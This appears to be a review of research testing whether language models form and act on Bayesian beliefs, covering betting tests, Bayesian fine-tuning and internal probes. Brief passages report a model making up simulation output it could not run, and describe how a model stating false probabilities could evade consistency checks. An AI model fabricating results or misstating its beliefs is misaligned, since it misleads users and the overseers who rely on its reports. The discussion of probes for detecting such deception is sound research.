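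In a harder version, the likelihoods have no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but sometimes made up the output when it had no way to run one. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the program's performance.

This is good evidence that recent models can compute a posterior from numbers in the prompt, but weaker evidence about how they revise their own beliefs. A game of Twenty Questions comes closer to testing that, because the model has to supply the likelihoods itself by judging how well each animal would fit the answers. Reasoning helped here too, but even Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for only about ten of the twenty questions.

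### How training can produce Bayesian behaviour

A network can learn to behave like a Bayesian agent without having Bayes' rule programmed into it. Suppose a network with memory is trained to predict coin flips. Each training sequence uses a new coin, whose bias is drawn from a uniform distribution, and the network sees only the flips. After 6 heads in 10 flips, the Bayesian probability that the next flip is heads is 7/12. This prediction has the lowest average error over all such coins, so training pushes the network towards it.

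Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this idea on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. The trained networks behaved like Bayes-optimal agents and had a similar computational structure, meaning that one system could approximately simulate the other. The training tasks supply the network's prior, so this result may not hold on very different tasks. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents are indifferent to risk and treat unknown odds like known ones, and gives training methods that make agents sensitive to risk and to whether the odds are known.

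Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian agent would. Their test uses the martingale property. If a Bayesian agent generates the next observation from its own prediction and adds it to the record, its prediction stays the same on average. For example, an agent that starts with a uniform prior and sees 6 heads in 10 flips gives heads a probability of 7/12. Generating a head raises this to 8/13 and generating a tail lowers it to 7/13, but the average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 7/12. The language models violated this property on simple artificial tasks, and the researchers concluded that such models are not Bayesian in general.

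Later work qualifies that conclusion. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that models are Bayesian only when we average over the possible orders of the examples. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove that the model has it.

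Developers can also train for Bayesian behaviour directly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights, sees which one the user wanted, and repeats this for five rounds. There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program can compute the exact posterior. The researchers fine-tuned some copies of a model on the users' actual choices and others on the program's recommendations, including its mistakes. Guessing at random would be right 33% of the time:

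| Assistant | Right after one round | Right after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, as released | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on users' choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the program's recommendations | 57% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, as released | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, as released | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Training on the program's guesses worked better than training on the right answers, probably because the guesses show what the evidence supports at each point. In the first round, the model has seen nothing that indicates which flight the user wants. The improvement also carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores before training are weak evidence about how current models would score.

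### Betting at known odds

If a system gives the bill a 0.6 probability of passing, a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes is worth 60 cents to it on average. If it wants money, it should buy the ticket for 50 cents and refuse to pay 70. A cautious system might decline the small expected gain at 50 cents, but it still shouldn't bet against the bill at that price, because it would expect to lose money.

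Pal and colleagues used open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, posted after the models' training data ended. They recorded each model's probability, then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to place the bet that would maximise a stated payoff. The models bet on the side their own probabilities favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models chose the wrong side in most cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so the errors weren't simply a failure to understand betting. Each model also tended to choose the same side when the researchers changed the payoff rule.

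The prompt may explain some of this, because it told the models that the market was fair. A model that took "fair" to mean that the market's probability was correct would have no reason to prefer either side. But partial deference doesn't explain the errors. If a model started at 0.6, saw a market probability of 0.8 and moved to 0.75, it should still bet against the event.

### Separating beliefs from goals

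A bet reveals a belief only if we know what the bettor wants. In the labelling game, a user gains 1 from a reliable answer and loses 2 from an unreliable one, so she checks an answer if she thinks it is reliable with probability 0.5. Another user might put the probability at 0.9 but lose 18 from an unreliable answer. For her, using the answer is worth 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9, so she checks it too. Expected utility depends only on each probability multiplied by its payoff, so the two users will always make the same choices if the second weighs every outcome of an unreliable answer nine times as heavily as the first does.

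Almost any behaviour fits some combination of beliefs and goals, which is called the *identification problem*. Yamin and colleagues note that if payoffs can also depend directly on what the agent has observed, every record of behaviour fits an agent that needs no beliefs because it values doing whatever it did in each situation.

A tester must therefore hold either the system's beliefs or its goal fixed to measure the other. Suppose a system accepts the goal of making money and is offered a ticket that pays $1 if some event happens. The highest price it will pay reveals the probability it assigns to that event. If the ticket instead pays $1 when a fair coin lands heads, the probability is fixed at one half, so the price reveals the system's goal. A system that won't pay 45 cents for the coin ticket probably dislikes risk or gambling.

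Yamin and colleagues also worked out what a tester can check without knowing the agent's payoffs, as long as those payoffs depend only on the action and the truth. Their tests compare stated probabilities with actions:

- *The stated probability must include everything the agent uses.* Take all the patients for whom a model says 0.3. Those it diagnoses should turn out to be ill no more often than those it doesn't. If the rates are 40% and 20%, the model's decisions draw on information that its stated probability leaves out.
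- *Actions must shift with the stated probability.* As it rises, the model should move towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill.

Under this assumption about payoffs, stated probabilities and actions provably can't reveal anything further. If both conditions hold, some nearly rational agent that truly held those beliefs would behave the same way.

The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. All 16 combinations of model setup and task failed the first condition, and one clearly failed the second. Knowing a model's action as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 15% for Llama, but only about 5% for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The stronger models' stated probabilities were therefore incomplete but useful. A model that deliberately stated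 false probabilities and acted as if they were true could meet both conditions.

In a game with other players, the tester also has to get the payoffs right. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses a game in which each player gets a private number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. A challenger gains 4 by catching a bluff and loses 2 by challenging an honest claim, so it is indifferent when a third of the claims are bluffs. In the Bayesian Nash equilibrium that the researchers computed, each claim open to challenge is a bluff a third of the time. An earlier version of the study derived its target from different payoffs, which would have made a correct player look wrong.

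The models differed in how their play compared with the corrected equilibrium. But departing from that equilibrium isn't necessarily a mistake, because the researchers don't claim that it is the only one, and the best response to an opponent who bluffs half the time is to challenge every time. A better test of whether a model acts on its beliefs would be to ask it how often its opponent bluffs and compare its challenges with its answer.

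### Stated, inferred and internal beliefs

Stated probabilities are the easiest evidence to collect. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, treats a model's stated probabilities as its beliefs without assuming that they correspond to anything inside it. These probabilities are enough to check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, but not to predict what it will do.

Another approach is to infer a belief from many responses. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) collected 16 responses to each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three of the responses gave a probability in some form, and 13 gave a decision. Some of the decision prompts posed the same problem in different words. In separate prompts, Smolin and Wilder told the model to act if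 the probability was above 1/3, told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and offered it a bet that won 2 or lost 1. An agent that maximises expected payoff should act in all three if its probability is above 1/3.

They then tested whether a single number for each case could predict the responses they had held back. For the most capable models, predictions from this number ranked those responses correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons. Gemma 3 4B and other weak models did much worse. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet, but GPT-5.6 Terra, from 2026, showed little sign of this. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other responses.

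That is much better than Pal and colleagues' betting results, probably in part because the models are newer. The studies also measure different things. A model that always requires a probability ten points too high will sometimes bet on the wrong side, but one hidden number can still predict its choices very well.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can differ from one chat to another. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This may explain some of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found, since they asked for probabilities and actions in separate chats. The model could have been consistent within each chat but reasoned differently across them.

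Researchers with access to a network can also look for beliefs inside it. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Qiu and colleagues' versions of Gemma 2 9B. These probes are simple formulas that predict the Bayesian program's beliefs from the network's internal activity. They worked best on the version trained on the program's recommendations, less well on the version trained on users' choices, and poorly on the model as released.

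A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal activity to insert a particular belief about the user. This partly changed the recommendations of the version trained on the program. Copying that version's beliefs into the version trained on users' choices made the second version's recommendations more Bayesian, but they still didn't match the first's. Training on users' choices, which were the right answers, had therefore left the model with less accurate beliefs and a worse way of turning them into recommendations than training on the program had.

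Training these probes required a known posterior, which a tester has for 624 types of traveller but not for most real questions. Where probes are available, they are especially useful for detecting deception, because a deceptive system states a probability it doesn't hold. If an assistant says its answer is reliable with probability 0.9, but its bets and internal activity both indicate 0.3, it probably doesn't believe the number it stated.
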